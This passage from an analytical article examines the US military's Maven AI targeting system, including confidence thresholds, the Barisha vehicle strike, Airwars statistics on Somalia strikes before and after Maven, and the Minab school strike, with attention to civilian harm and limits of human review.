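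No published account appears to name the person or office that decides how high a detection must score to appear on the screen. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a system in which computer-vision models find possible targets in satellite or drone imagery, each appears in a yellow box, and analysts check the labels. NGA has been responsible for producing the models, Palantir builds the platform, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office took over its management under a March 2026 order. Any of them could control the setting or leave it to the users.

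Officially, the software only nominates possible targets. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Manson that it used AI tools to generate "points of interest", a term for everything that comes before a decision to target. People may have little time to check each one. On its busiest day, the 18th Airborne Corps passed 267 of them to Ukraine with Maven's help, or about one every five and a half minutes. Kraus quotes an officer saying "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession.

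### The vehicle at Barisha

A target nomination can be correct but incomplete and still lead to an attack. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance was focused on the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on Manson's book for Maven's role, reports that Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it.

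The attack killed two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat lost his right arm and partly lost the use of his left hand. He told the American broadcaster NPR that the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after NPR investigated the attack but never released the results.

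No one has reported an error by the software at Barisha, where it detected a vehicle that was there. A stricter threshold might have kept the vehicle from the commander's view, but only by missing a real object, and in a different raid the same kind of miss could have led to soldiers' deaths. A confidence score for "vehicle" does not indicate whether the people inside are fighters. Maven's team considered it a breakthrough when the software detected a person hiding in bushes during a raid in Somalia. A similar detection at Barisha led, by Barakat's account, to the deaths of two civilians.

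The public does not know what score or label the software gave, what else the commander saw, or how long he had to decide, all of which would help settle the matter.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's article appeared in November 2026 as a joint project of The Intercept and Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths from air strikes. It compares American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny, summarising The Intercept's article, gives these counts from Airwars:

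| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from strikes being deadlier on average. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 out of 64 to a little over 30 out of 153, a rise small enough that it could be due to chance.

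The timing doesn't establish that Maven caused the increase in strikes and civilian deaths. The Intercept names other causes. Earlier in 2017 President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which freed strikes there from Obama's near-certainty standard, a different kind of threshold. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role. Any of these changes could have produced the increase without any software.

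Another reason for doubt is that operators disconnected Maven soon after it arrived, so it had no effect on what they did for some of the two years counted as "after". A better comparison would separate strikes that used Maven from strikes that didn't, but the number of American strikes it assisted remains classified (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*).

The military may not have the information either. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in particular air strikes. If that is true, nobody can measure how often Maven's nominations led to mistaken strikes, and current American practice gives little reason to hope that a fixed threshold would let investigators replay a strike.

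The same lack of data weakens the opposite claim, that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Shabibi finds no evidence for it. In 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul, carried out without Maven's help, killed ten Afghan civilians. Kraus quotes a member of the Maven team who believed they would have lived if the military had adopted the software sooner. Given the example of the farmer in the field, that is possible. But a detector that correctly labelled the car in Kabul as a car would have changed nothing unless it had also drawn attention to the people around it.

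The choice of Somalia was itself a judgment about the consequences of errors. Manson told Hendrix that the team chose the country partly because a failure there would not "ruffle so many feathers". Maven's integration lead, Colin Carroll, called it "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts. Testing where fewer influential people would object lowered the cost of a false positive in the formula by reducing potential embarrassment to the Pentagon, but a wrongly identified Somali would be harmed as much as anyone else.

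### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, a missile struck a girls' primary school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian officials said the strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Because American forces were using Maven in the campaign, many people suspected AI had chosen the target.

In March, The New York Times reported the preliminary findings of an American military inquiry. According to the findings, the United States struck the school by mistake because officers at Central Command had created the target's coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once belonged to an adjoining naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but it had been fenced off from the base years before the attack. Officials told the newspaper that human error was more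 likely to be the cause than new technology.

If those findings are right, no confidence threshold would have prevented the strike. A classifier could have correctly identified a building at the site with a score of 0.99. The mistake was in the record of who used the building, much as the error in Gaza was about who now had a militant's phone. Someone needed to check the site again. Commanders could require this by limiting the age of the imagery behind any attack on a fixed target, though someone would have to choose that limit too. Software could have helped by searching recent images for signs of civilian use, such as a playground, and a low threshold would have been the cautious setting for that search.
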